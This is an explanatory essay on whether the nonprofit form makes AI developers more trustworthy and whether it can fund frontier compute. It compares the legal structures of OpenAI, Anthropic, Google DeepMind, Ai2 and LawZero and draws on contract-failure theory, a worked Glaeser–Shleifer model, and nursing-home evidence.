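# Nonprofit AI developers: whether the form earns trust, and whether it can pay for frontier compute

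## What a nonprofit is, and how the leading AI developers are organised

A nonprofit is an organisation that may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. Many hospitals, universities and museums are nonprofits. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also began as one in 2015, although a company with shareholders now runs its business. The form's appeal for a developer of powerful AI is that people who cannot take the profits have less reason to cut corners to increase them. The drawback is that a nonprofit cannot sell shares, and the most capable AI systems cost more to build than almost any donor can give. Economists and lawyers had studied both effects for decades, often with hospitals and nursing homes in mind, before anyone applied that work to AI.

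Despite the name, a nonprofit may charge for what it sells, take in more than it spends and pay its staff well. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), the law professors Hwang and Lund give the examples of Civica, which makes generic drugs, and AAA, an American federation of motor clubs that funds itself through roadside assistance. They add that the managers of such businesses typically earn high salaries.

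A nonprofit has no owners with a claim on its surplus. Suppose a nonprofit laboratory takes in $100 million from its customers in a year and spends $90 million. It can put the remaining $10 million into next year's research, keep it as a reserve or give it to another cause, but its directors cannot divide the money among themselves. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann named this rule the nondistribution constraint in 1980.

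The constraint applies to the surplus and not to wages, which are an ordinary cost. To stop directors from getting round it by paying themselves whatever they like, the law also requires that pay be reasonable. In the United States, the tax authority can levy penalty taxes on insiders who take too much out of a charity. The requirement is hard to enforce because no formula determines what a chief executive or a sought-after AI researcher is worth. People who run a nonprofit can therefore be paid well, but they cannot own a share of it that they could sell or keep after leaving.

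### The three rights in a share

A share in an ordinary company gives its holder three distinct rights. The first is a right to income, meaning a portion of any profit the company pays out. The second is a right to vote for the directors, who hire and dismiss the managers. The third is a right to the proceeds of a sale, which are the full price if the holder sells the share to someone else, or part of the price if a buyer takes over the whole company.

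A company that pays no dividends can still raise money because its shareholders have the right to sell their shares. Investors paid $83 a share when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold stock to the public in November 2026. A buyer at that price need not expect a dividend soon, only that other people will later pay more because the company's profits will be larger or closer by then. Selling shares therefore lets a company raise cash today on the strength of profits that are years away. A nonprofit may have equally good prospects, but it cannot raise money this way because it has no shares to sell.

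A company can also split these ownership rights among different holders. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has long had one class of share with ten votes, another with one vote and a third with none. Anthropic has gone further and issued shares that let their holders elect directors but give them no claim on profits. So with an AI developer, it is often more useful to ask who holds each of the three rights than to ask who owns the company.

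Nobody has a right to a nonprofit's income or to the proceeds of a sale. If the organisation sells its business, the money stays in the organisation or goes to another with a similar purpose. Somebody must still choose the directors, and who does so depends on the legal form.

### Four legal forms

A charity is a nonprofit whose purpose the law recognises as a benefit to the public, such as education or scientific research. A motor club that serves its own members can be a nonprofit without being a charity. American charities usually come under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts them from most income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. Nobody receives the profits. Directors commonly choose their own successors. If they misuse the charity's assets, chiefly the state attorney general can sue, and customers or donors rarely can. This power has mattered to OpenAI, which spent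 nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it completed its reorganisation in October 2025, according to *Our structure*.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing its shares, the company's directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. By default, a PBC's shareholders elect its board, and they receive its profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, even though the company's charter promises the public a benefit. Those who sue must together own at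 least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

The PBC form is thus weaker than its name suggests. OpenAI describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", but the statute requires the board to balance that mission against other interests, and a board can do so in good faith while giving the mission little weight. A PBC is also not bound by the nondistribution constraint, so it may distribute all of its profits.

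A foundation-owned company is a business controlled by a nonprofit foundation. The standard example is the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and Hwang and Lund also name Rolex and IKEA. The foundation holds enough votes to elect the company's board, and the foundation's own directors usually choose their successors. The company pays its profits as dividends to its shareholders, and the foundation is sometimes the only one. The foundation spends its dividends on its purpose, which in Carlsberg's case is basic research. Any outside shareholders can sue the company's directors, as they could elsewhere. The foundation has no owners who could sue its directors, so the state supervises them. The form is common in Denmark, where Hwang and Lund cite a count of roughly 1,400 such foundations.

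The last and least familiar form is the purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue them if they manage it badly. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of beneficiaries, so its founding document has to specify who appoints the trustees and who can sue to enforce the aim. The trust receives profits only if it owns something that produces them, and it has power over a company's board only if it holds shares with the right to elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust of this type. The original 2023 design had five trustees and was meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

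A mission body is a foundation or trust that can choose a company's directors in order to protect a purpose, whether or not it owns a share of the profits. A company can be a PBC and also have a mission body above it, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have a version of this structure.

### Frontier compute

The cost of frontier compute is largely why they did not remain, or become, plain charities. Frontier compute means the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI models as capable as the best available. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic (2026) sold about $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to seven companies whose businesses give a fair idea of what this involves. Nvidia and AMD design the processors that do most of the calculation. Broadcom helps other firms design their own chips, Micron makes memory, and TSMC, which invested through an affiliate, manufactures chips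 designed by others. Google and Microsoft run data centres and rent out the computers inside them. Frontier compute also requires land, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity.

Most of this has to be in place before customers pay for anything. A developer must train a model before it can sell access to it, and training occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Long before training starts, somebody has to order the chips, put up the building and connect it to a power supply, and they will want a promise of payment first. The developer therefore signs contracts that run for years, based on revenue it only expects to have, and it still owes the money if the customers do not come.

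A developer's compute commitments can far exceed what it has already spent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and thought it would need more. He also reported that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand. Capital on this scale covers bills as they fall due and persuades suppliers that the developer will be able to pay later ones.

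### Where the main developers stand

OpenAI now consists of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group PBC. Through special voting rights, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and, according to OpenAI, can replace them at any time. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, says that only the Foundation has the right to hire directors, but that its right to fire them is not exclusive. When the reorganisation closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

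That stake made the Foundation worth $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was in shares, and the other $26.8 billion was in rights to more. The Foundation had started the year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during it. Its wealth is a holding in an AI company rather than money that could fund one. The company still needs outside money. In June 2026 it filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public, without committing to a date, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

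Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never been a nonprofit. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of its directors, while a company belonging to the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Hwang and Lund count Anthropic as a "nonprofit enterprise" because they use the term for any business that a nonprofit or a similar charitable body controls. This is a reasonable way to group companies by who governs them, but it is misleading about who gets the money, since Anthropic's profits belong to its shareholders and the trust has no claim to them.

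Google DeepMind has the simplest structure. It is the AI laboratory of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a conventional publicly traded company. No separate body oversees it to protect a mission, and Alphabet's directors do not have a PBC director's duty to balance profit against a public purpose. It can draw on the earnings of Google's other businesses, so it does not have to raise money for compute from outsiders itself.

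The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a charity in Seattle that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, created in 2014. It openly publishes its models and the data and tools behind them, and was still releasing new models at the end of November 2026. Its money comes mainly from a foundation linked to Allen's estate. GeekWire also mentions a five-year, $152 million project backed by the National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia. That is a large grant for academic research, but Anthropic received about 600 times as much from its public offering alone. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reported that Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and the head of its language-model work were leaving for Microsoft, and linked the departures to a change in how Ai2 is funded.

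LawZero is a nonprofit safety laboratory in Montreal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. It is trying to build an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a check on other systems. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reported that part of the money will go to a partnership for computing capacity in Canada. Of the five developers, only LawZero has governments as its largest announced backers.

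| Developer | Legal form | Who has a claim on the profits | Can it sell shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a charity | Shareholders, including the charity (26% in October 2025) | Yes, privately so far; it filed papers for a public sale in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust that elects most directors | Shareholders, but not the trust | Yes, on the stock market since November 2026 |
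| Google DeepMind | Part of a conventional company | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet can |
| Ai2 | Charity | Nobody | No |
| LawZero | Nonprofit | Nobody | No |

Ai2 and LawZero, the two developers in the table that have given up profit entirely, also have by far the least money. Five cases cannot settle whether the legal form is the cause, since both set out to do research and have never tried to sell AI to hundreds of millions of people. But the cases do suggest two questions. If a developer gives up the right to pay profits to its owners, or hands control to a body with no interest in those profits, what can customers and the public rely on that they could not before? And how much compute can such a developer afford?

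## Why giving up profit can make a producer trustworthy

In 1963 the economist Kenneth Arrow published an article on why medical care differs from most other goods. A patient cannot try an operation beforehand and often cannot tell afterwards whether it was the right one, so has to trust whoever recommends it. Arrow thought this helped explain why so few hospitals aimed at a profit, since people who have to trust an adviser are wary of one who earns more by selling them more.

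Hansmann built a general theory on this idea in 1980. He used "patron" for anyone who buys from, gives to or otherwise deals with an organisation and so relies on it. "Contract failure" is his term for when patrons cannot check or enforce the promises made to them. An ordinary contract then does little to protect them, so they look for another reason to believe they will get what they paid for.

### Where contracts fail

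Hansmann found contract failure in three settings. One is buying for a distant recipient. Someone who gives $100 to the relief charity CARE is in effect paying it to deliver food to strangers abroad, and will never meet them to ask whether the food arrived. Another is paying for a public good, such as a public television programme, which people can use without paying and without leaving less for anyone else. A donor can see that the programme aired, but not whether the donation improved it.

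The remaining setting is complex personal services, such as nursing care and child care. The customer pays in the ordinary way but has trouble judging the work, and often someone else receives it. For example, a parent pays for a child's schooling, but its defects may appear only as the child grows up (Vlassopoulos, 2009, *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*).

In all of these settings, a company could take the money, deliver less than it promised and pay the difference to its owners. The nondistribution constraint forbids that payment. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (Ellman, 1982) gives a version of the argument that it credits to Estelle James. A business receives a gift whether or not it produces anything more, so its manager has no reason to produce more in response and will keep the money. If the law forbids this, the manager has to spend the gift inside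 the organisation, and some of it should reach the people the donor wanted to help.

Ellman, a law professor who had helped draft California's nonprofit code, accepted much of this for donors but objected to treating donors and customers alike. A customer who buys a carrot knows she has received it, and a parent who pays for a nursery place knows the nursery has admitted the child and is only unsure how good the care is. A donor may not know whether the gift changed anything. Suppose an alumna gives money to a university for student aid. She can check that some students receive aid, but the university may have moved an equal sum of its own money from aid to research.

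The nondistribution constraint does not stop that kind of substitution. According to Ellman, it solves a donor's problem completely only if the donor does not mind which lawful use the money goes to, prefers any lawful use to the unlawful ones, and can tell whether the organisation obeys the rules. Few donors can check compliance themselves. But a state attorney general is more likely to discover that insiders took the money than a donor is to discover whether it fed anyone, so the constraint helps even when Ellman's conditions are not met.

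Ellman thought control was the better protection for customers. The members of a social club are its customers and also elect its board, so they can replace managers who serve them badly. This argument is reasonable for clubs but harder to apply to a nursing home, whose residents may be unable to run an election.

A more awkward problem for Hansmann's theory is that many industries have contract failure but no nonprofits. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation* (1997) gives the example of car repair. Few drivers can tell whether the garage really had to replace the part, yet garages are run for profit. Vlassopoulos says the same of legal and business services. Hwang and Lund, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025), say that Hansmann's theory explained a great deal in its time but argue that the world has since changed. To explain why hospitals are often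 nonprofit and garages are not, the theory needs to account for the drawbacks of the nonprofit form as well as its benefits.

### A model with a selfish founder

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) asked why a founder who cares only about personal gain would ever give up the right to profit. Their answer is that customers will pay more to a founder they have less reason to fear.

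The model concerns non-contractible quality, which no court could enforce even if the customer can see it. This differs from Hansmann's problem, in which customers lack information. In the model's case, a school can replace a gifted teacher with a cheaper, duller one who has the same certificate. The parents may notice within a week, but they could not prove in court that the school had broken its contract.

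Glaeser and Shleifer first worked the idea out for a founder who has to put in effort to cut costs. Events run in this order:

1. The founder chooses nonprofit or for-profit form, and buyers know which.
2. The founder sells one unit of the product. The buyer pays the price up front, and the contract covers whatever parts of quality a court could check.
3. The founder decides how much effort, E, to put into cutting costs. This saves K(E) in cash. The easy savings come first, so each further unit of effort saves less than the one before. It also lowers non-contractible quality by an amount worth mE to the buyer, where m measures how much the buyer minds.
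4. The founder delivers the product.

A for-profit founder takes the surplus home as cash, but a nonprofit founder has to spend it inside the organisation and can enjoy it only as perquisites, such as a fine office, long holidays or short working days. The nonprofit founder would prefer cash, so values a dollar of perquisites at only d dollars, where d is less than 1.

Let K′(E) be the cash that one more unit of effort would save. The for-profit founder stops when the saving only just makes up for the effort, where K′(E) = 1. The same effort is as burdensome for the nonprofit founder, but each dollar saved is worth only d to them, so they stop where dK′(E) = 1. Since d is less than 1, the nonprofit founder stops sooner, and quality falls by less.

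Neither founder considers the buyer's loss at this point, because the buyer has already paid. But buyers can predict how each founder will behave. They lower the price they are willing to pay to reflect the expected loss of quality, but by less for a nonprofit. The higher price rewards the nonprofit's founder for accepting what Glaeser and Shleifer call soft incentives, which means choosing in advance to gain less personally from cutting costs or raising profit in order to reassure others.

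Whether the reward is large enough depends on how much surplus there is to give up. Let S be the surplus before any effort or loss of quality, which is what buyers would pay for the product at full quality minus the ordinary cost of making it. Let F be the effort that a for-profit founder would choose and N the effort that a nonprofit founder would choose. The founder prefers nonprofit form if

d[S − mN + K(N)] − N > S − mF + K(F) − F.

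The left side is the nonprofit's surplus, discounted because the founder has to take it as perquisites, less the founder's effort. The right side is what the same founder would have in cash. Rearranging the terms separates the benefit of the form from its cost:

[K(N) − N − mN] − [K(F) − F − mF] > (1 − d)[S − mN + K(N)].

The left side is what a founder would gain from credibly promising buyers less cost-cutting. The right side is what the founder loses by taking the surplus as perquisites, and only this side contains S.

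### The model in numbers

Suppose K(E) = 2√E, d = 0.8 and m = 2, with results in thousands of dollars. One more unit of effort then saves 1/√E. The for-profit founder chooses the effort at which 1/√E = 1, which is 1. The nonprofit founder chooses the effort at which 0.8/√E = 1, which is 0.64.

| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting effort | 1 | 0.64 |
| Costs saved | 2 | 1.6 |
| Amount buyers take off the price | 2 | 1.28 |
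| Surplus left in the organisation, if S = 2 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Founder's gain after effort, if S = 2 | 1 | 1.216 |
| Surplus left in the organisation, if S = 10 | 10 | 10.32 |
| Founder's gain after effort, if S = 10 | 9 | 7.616 |

When S is 2, the founder does better with a nonprofit, with a payoff of 1.216 against 1 for a for-profit. This holds even if the founder does not care about the customers. Being believed adds 0.68 to the founder's payoff, and having to take the surplus as perquisites subtracts 0.464.

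When S is 10, being believed is still worth 0.68, because the founder's effort and the buyers' loss are unchanged. But the founder now has to turn a much larger surplus into perquisites, which costs 2.064. The founder ends up with 9 under the for-profit form and 7.616 under the nonprofit form. With these numbers, the founder switches to the for-profit form once S passes 3.08.

For any given surplus S, the founder chooses the nonprofit form when m, which measures how much buyers care about quality, is above a cutoff, and the for-profit form when m is below it. The cutoff is about 1.56 when S is 2 and about 4.84 when S is 10, so in the more profitable business a lapse in quality has to hurt buyers roughly three times as much before the founder will give up the right to profit.

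This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that developers of very profitable AI systems will choose to be nonprofits. High profits remove the founder's motive for offering the assurance, but customers need it as much as before. A nonprofit with S at 10 would still cut quality by less than a company would, so its customers would gain just as much in quality.

The example also shows that the assurance is only partial. A founder who counted the buyer's loss as their own would choose a cost-cutting effort of about 0.11. The nonprofit founder chooses 0.64, which is closer to the company's 1 than to 0.11.

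A stricter constraint would weaken incentives further but also reduce the founder's gain. If perquisites were worth only 50 cents on the dollar, effort would fall to 0.25, and when S is 2 the founder's gain would fall to exactly 1, no more than a company would give. Under any stricter rule, the founder in this example would choose for-profit form. If instead the founder can get nearly the full value of the surplus, for instance through a generous salary that no regulator challenges, d is close to 1 and a nonprofit behaves almost like a company. The theory therefore depends on deciding what counts as reasonable pay, which is difficult.

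Many nonprofits add other safeguards to the ban on distributing profits. Glaeser and Shleifer mention boards made up of donors, who do not want their gifts spent on the director's office, and religious orders that limit what their members may consume. Both make the surplus less tempting to the people in charge. The arrangement also depends on the founder being unable to charge higher prices as a nonprofit and later convert the organisation into a company.

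### Whether nonprofits would cheat too

In this version of the model, the founder holds back from cutting costs only because it is hard work. That assumption fits some cases, such as a manager who spends months finding cheaper suppliers. In many others, lower quality saves work as well as money. A care worker who skips a visit does less work, and the employer may save an hour's wages.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), an article in the American Business Law Journal, disputes this part of the theory. It argues that managers of nonprofits and companies alike want more income, more leisure or both, so both will provide poor quality, which takes less effort and costs less. Customers can see prices even when they cannot see quality, and they will not pay extra for quality they cannot confirm. The price then falls until neither kind of producer can afford to offer more than the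 lowest quality. The article concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, both founders maximise their own gain, yet they choose different amounts of cost-cutting. This counters part of the article's argument, that it is a mistake to compare a nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with a company manager's because each will do whatever is best for himself or herself. Prices need not fall either, because if legal form changes behaviour, buyers who know the form can pay nonprofits more without inspecting anything.

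The point about effort is much stronger. Glaeser and Shleifer partly anticipate it in the published version of their model, which leaves out effort altogether. They suppose that the founder suffers some non-financial harm when quality is low, which could be a guilty conscience or a damaged reputation. Let b be this harm for each unit by which quality, q, falls short, and let c′(q) be the cash cost of one more unit of quality. A for-profit founder improves quality until c′(q) = b, while a nonprofit founder, for whom a dollar is worth only d, continues until dc′(q) = b.

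Suppose that providing quality q costs q²/2, so that one more unit costs about q. If b is 1 and d is 0.8, the company provides quality of 1 and the nonprofit provides 1.25. If b is zero, neither provides any quality beyond what a court can enforce. The nondistribution constraint makes money matter less to the founder, but this helps the customer only if the founder also cares about something else that favours the customer.

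Glaeser and Shleifer make the same point. Their result holds when short-changing patrons harms the patrons, brings in money, and also has a non-financial downside for the founder. Their dispute with the 2026 article is therefore about how often that last condition holds. A founder who is lazy as well as selfish, and whose reputation does not suffer, will provide poor service under either legal form, while one who takes some pride in the work will provide better service as a nonprofit. Many people who run hospitals and schools probably have some of this pride, but the theory gives no reason to expect it of any particular person.

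The model treats d as fixed, but money may also matter more to a nonprofit at some times than at others. Warren, in *Nonprofits and The Power of Weak Incentives*, suggests that the first few dollars of surplus are worth nearly as much to a nonprofit as to a company because they keep it from closing, while later dollars go to things its managers value less. This would explain why, as he reports, nonprofits act more like companies as their finances worsen. If so, the nonprofit form protects patrons least when the nonprofit is struggling to survive.

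*Agents Without Principals* takes the doubt further and argues that organisations of all kinds have come to behave alike. They depend on whoever supplies their resources, and they copy one another. An organisation without shareholders still has managers, and a ban on distributing profits does not remove their interest in growth or prestige. Glaeser and Shleifer simplify heavily by assuming that their founder has no interest in size for its own sake.

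### Legal form as a signal

Giving up profit changes what a founder does, and it might also reveal what the founder was like to begin with. Parents who know nothing about the head of a new nonprofit school may reason that someone mainly interested in money would have set it up as a company.

Choosing nonprofit form is a believable signal of concern for quality only if founders who care less about quality lose more by choosing it. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, they usually do. Founders with a higher b, who are more bothered by poor quality, are more likely to choose nonprofit form because they intended to spend money on quality anyway and lose less by promising not to keep it. Glaeser and Shleifer don't write out a full signalling model, but they say one would be easy to construct.

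Nonprofit form is most informative about founders whom customers don't know. If everybody already knows that a founder is devoted to quality, customers will pay a high price whatever the legal form, and the founder may as well take the profit. Glaeser and Shleifer's example is Mother Teresa, who could presumably have run a company without anyone doubting her care for the poor.

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* raises a better objection, which is that inefficient producers also give up little by becoming nonprofits, because they would have made little or no profit anyway. In the numerical example, the founder who chose to be a nonprofit when S was 2 and the one who chose to be a company when S was 10 cared equally little about quality, and differed only in how profitable their businesses were. A customer who knows only that a school is a nonprofit therefore cannot tell whether its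 founder cares about quality or just expected to make little profit.

The signal should therefore be clearest when a founder gives up profits that were clearly available. A selfish founder would not choose the nonprofit form in such a case, and even a conscientious one would choose it only if they cared very much about quality. Such cases will be rare, and customers who encounter one have good reason to be impressed.

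Vlassopoulos observes that the theory also fails if customers do not notice the legal form. *Non-Profit Status and Relational Sanctions* (Choi, 2015) cites research finding that nonprofits do not seem to advertise their status much in telephone directories or online, which would be odd if customers were paying extra for that status.

### Why donors prefer nonprofits, and when they stop giving

Donors have more reason than customers to care about legal form, because they cannot take their money back, whereas a customer who is unhappy with a doctor can get a second opinion or go elsewhere. Glaeser and Shleifer think this may be why there are nonprofit hospitals but not nonprofit doctors, and why universities are usually nonprofits while vocational schools, which rely on fees, are not. It also partly answers the puzzle about garages, since they don't receive donations.

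A donor who pays for a professorship in a chosen subject is much like a customer, because the donor wants that particular professorship. An unrestricted gift to a hospital or theatre is harder to explain, because the donor asks for nothing specific in return and only hopes that the institution will be better.

In the model, an unrestricted gift to a company does not improve quality. The founder has already weighed each dollar of cost against the discomfort of lower quality, and being richer does not change that comparison, so the founder keeps the whole gift.

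In the model, donations raise the quality of a nonprofit's product if each additional perquisite, such as a good office, is worth less to the founder than the last. A gift pays for some of these perquisites, so the founder values the next dollar less and is less tempted to save it at the customer's expense. This holds even when the donor attaches no conditions, which gives donors a reason unrelated to tax relief to prefer nonprofits.

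In the model, however, other income has the same effect as a gift, so donations fall by a dollar for every dollar the organisation gets from elsewhere. Suppose a donor wants a clinic to have $100 million beyond its costs, enough to make its managers relaxed about money. The donor gives $70 million if the clinic earns $30 million of this from patients, but only $40 million if it earns $60 million.

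Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why American state universities have found it harder to raise donations than private ones. They note that Yale and Harvard got most of their money from state governments until the early nineteenth century and turned to private donors only when the states cut them off. The service organisation City Year had great trouble finding donors at first, apparently because it already received large sums of public money.

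Donations probably fall by less than a dollar for each dollar earned from sales. American research on government grants, which the two economists also cite, generally finds that grants displace much, but not all, of private giving. Still, a nonprofit cannot expect to have both large sales and large donations, because donors feel less needed when it sells successfully.

This gives nonprofits a reason to keep themselves short of cash. A rich university may limit its spending to 5% of its endowment each year, or require separate funding for every new project. On Glaeser and Shleifer's account, these limits reassure donors that their gifts will still make a difference, even though they can look like pleading poverty from outside.

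Eldar (2026), in *The Organization of Social Enterprise*, questions whether donors always need the nonprofit form. In his model, founders who receive donations can either give people benefits, such as training, or do business with the people they want to help, for instance by hiring them. Doing business with people reveals their abilities. When those abilities vary a great deal, both nonprofit and for-profit founders choose to do business, and the quality of the help is the same. Eldar's argument is about charities that serve particular people, so it applies less to gifts for research, where there may be no particular beneficiaries to hire.

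### Customers who come back

The discussion so far has covered only a single sale. But most schools, nursing homes and software sellers hope to stay in business, and a customer who feels cheated can leave and warn others. Vlassopoulos asked what happens to Glaeser and Shleifer's argument when the founder and customers deal with each other repeatedly.

In his version, customers pay for high quality as long as the founder keeps providing it. If the founder ever cheats, from then on they pay only for the lower quality they would expect in a single sale. The founder therefore weighs a one-time gain from cheating against a loss in every later period.

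When the threat works, for-profit founders do better than nonprofit founders. The nonprofit's advantage was that customers believed it, so once they believe a company too, the constraint on taking profit only reduces what the founder gets. In the earlier example with S at 2, a for-profit founder whom customers trusted would cut costs only as far as they would have chosen themselves, and would end up with about 2.33. A nonprofit founder with an equally good reputation would get about 1.85, because part of the surplus is still lost in turning it into perquisites. Without a reputation, the best either could do was 1.216.

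The threat depends on the founder's patience, which Vlassopoulos measures by how much a dollar in the next period is worth today. Assuming the same quadratic cost of quality, he finds that neither a nonprofit nor a company can sustain a reputation if the founder values next period's dollar at less than 50 cents. The results are then the same as for a single sale, and nonprofits serve the customers who care most about quality. A founder who is patient enough always chooses to run a company and provides high quality.

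In between, only a nonprofit can keep up high quality for the customers who value it most. This range can be very narrow. Vlassopoulos's formula puts it between 50 cents and about 51 cents with the values he uses to draw his chart. Other values would widen it, but with these, almost all of the nonprofit form's advantage comes from situations in which reputation does not work at all.

Those situations are not rare. The threat of losing customers works only if they find out what quality they received soon enough for their reaction to hurt. If the damage takes ten years to show, the founder may have retired. The threat also fails if everybody knows which sale will be the last, since the founder has nothing to lose by cheating then and customers will foresee it. Vlassopoulos mentions published report cards as one way for customers to learn about hospitals and schools. Where nobody can compile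 an honest report card, his case for companies is weak.

Choi considered the case where customers can see a result but not its cause. A patient may do badly because the hospital skimped or because the illness was severe. If customers never punished bad results, they would encourage skimping, so they have to stay away for a time after bad results, even though some of the producers they punish will have done nothing wrong.

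The length of boycott customers need to deter a producer from skimping depends on how much the producer would gain by it. A company's founder keeps all the money saved, so only a long boycott will work. A nonprofit's founder gains less, so a shorter one is enough. A selfish founder might therefore accept a nonprofit's smaller income in ordinary years in exchange for shorter boycotts. The nonprofit form is most attractive when profit margins are thin and when results are a poor guide to effort, which makes undeserved boycotts frequent.

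Choi also assumes that perquisites become harder to extract as they grow, because the number of corner offices is limited and a large payout is more likely to attract the authorities. This rising difficulty is what weakens the temptation. He concludes that regulators should worry less about small perquisites and concentrate on stopping large distributions.

In Choi's model, nonprofits and companies provide the same quality on average because customers adjust their threats to ensure it. Glaeser and Shleifer instead predict that nonprofits will be better in ways that contracts cannot cover. These predictions are hard to tell apart because anything researchers can measure reliably is likely to be something a contract could have specified. Glaeser and Shleifer would therefore also expect many comparisons of hospitals and nursing homes to find little difference.

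## Whether nonprofits in other industries behave better

Researchers have compared nonprofit and for-profit care since the 1960s, and their reviews still disagree. One reason, which follows from Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, is that the aspects of quality that contracts cannot cover are also hard to measure. Researchers can count nurses or bedsores, but inspectors can too, so regulation may already have pushed both kinds of provider to the same standard on these measures. A study that finds no difference therefore cannot show whether legal form has no effect or affects something nobody recorded.

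The records can also mislead. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed 294 American home nursing agencies that had changed owner. Their star ratings rose afterwards, especially if they went from nonprofit or public to for-profit. But insurance claims showed no change in hospital admissions or emergency visits, and staffing fell. Agencies supply much of the data behind the ratings, so the higher ratings alone don't show that the new owners improved care.

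Even with a good measure, selection can distort the comparison. A nursing home may have poor results because its patients were sicker when they arrived. A nonprofit may give good care because its founder was conscientious and would have run a company just as well. Someone choosing a nursing home needs to account only for how sick the patients were, since good care is welcome whatever the reason. A government considering requiring nonprofit form also needs to know whether the form changes anyone's behaviour.

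### Nursing homes

The economist Burton Weisbrod reported in 1988 that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep residents quiet, and a home that relies on them may not be breaking any contract. Sedative use is therefore a rare case where researchers can measure an aspect of quality that contracts can't specify. But a simple comparison can't rule out that the for-profit homes had more agitated residents, or separate the effect of the legal form from the character of the people who chose it.

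*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies, most of them American, with results from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofits in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. The other 39 had less consistent results.

They then pooled the four most common measures. Nonprofit homes had 11% more staff or better-trained staff, and in the studies that counted hours, the difference was about 25 minutes per resident per day. The share of residents with pressure ulcers was about 0.6 percentage points lower. Nonprofits also used physical restraints less and had fewer violations at inspections, but chance could explain both differences. The staffing results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, and country, date and the quality of the statistical adjustments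 did not explain the variation.

The clearest difference is in staffing, which is odd because in Glaeser and Shleifer's model both kinds of producer deliver the same contractible quality, and a contract could easily specify a number of nurses. Extra staff might even be a perquisite, since they make everyone's shift easier. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) cites research against this reading, which found that homes with more nurses leave residents in bed less, help them more with eating and have fewer pressure ulcers.

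Most of the 82 studies could adjust only for recorded differences between patients. *Effect of Nursing Home Ownership on the Quality of Post-Acute Care* (Grabowski, Feng and colleagues, 2013) addressed this problem by comparing each patient's distance to the nearest nonprofit home with their distance to the nearest for-profit one. It studied patients newly admitted after a hospital stay in 2004 and early 2005. People tend to choose a home close to where they live, so patients who lived relatively close to a nonprofit were more likely to go there, and this difference in distance should be unrelated to how ill they were. Economists call a factor like this an instrument and use it to approximate random assignment.

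With the instrument, patients in nonprofit homes had fewer hospital admissions within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning. Ronald and colleagues report that a companion study of long-stay residents also found fewer hospital admissions from nonprofits, and that the two studies covered almost 14,000 homes. Without the instrument, ownership had no systematic relationship to quality, according to a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Effect of nursing home ownership on quality* (2013). This difference would arise if nonprofits admitted patients who were sicker in ways the records missed.

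This is the best evidence that patients do better in nonprofit homes, although it would be misleading if people who live near nonprofits are healthier to begin with. The instrument spreads patients across homes almost at random, but founders were not randomly assigned a legal form, so the evidence does not show that the nonprofit form is the cause.

Private-equity buyouts of nursing homes come closer to testing the effect of incentives, because the same home passes to an owner with a stronger interest in profit. Private-equity firms buy businesses, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within a few years. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) points out that researchers could compare these firms with ordinary for-profit owners because so many American nursing homes were already for-profit.

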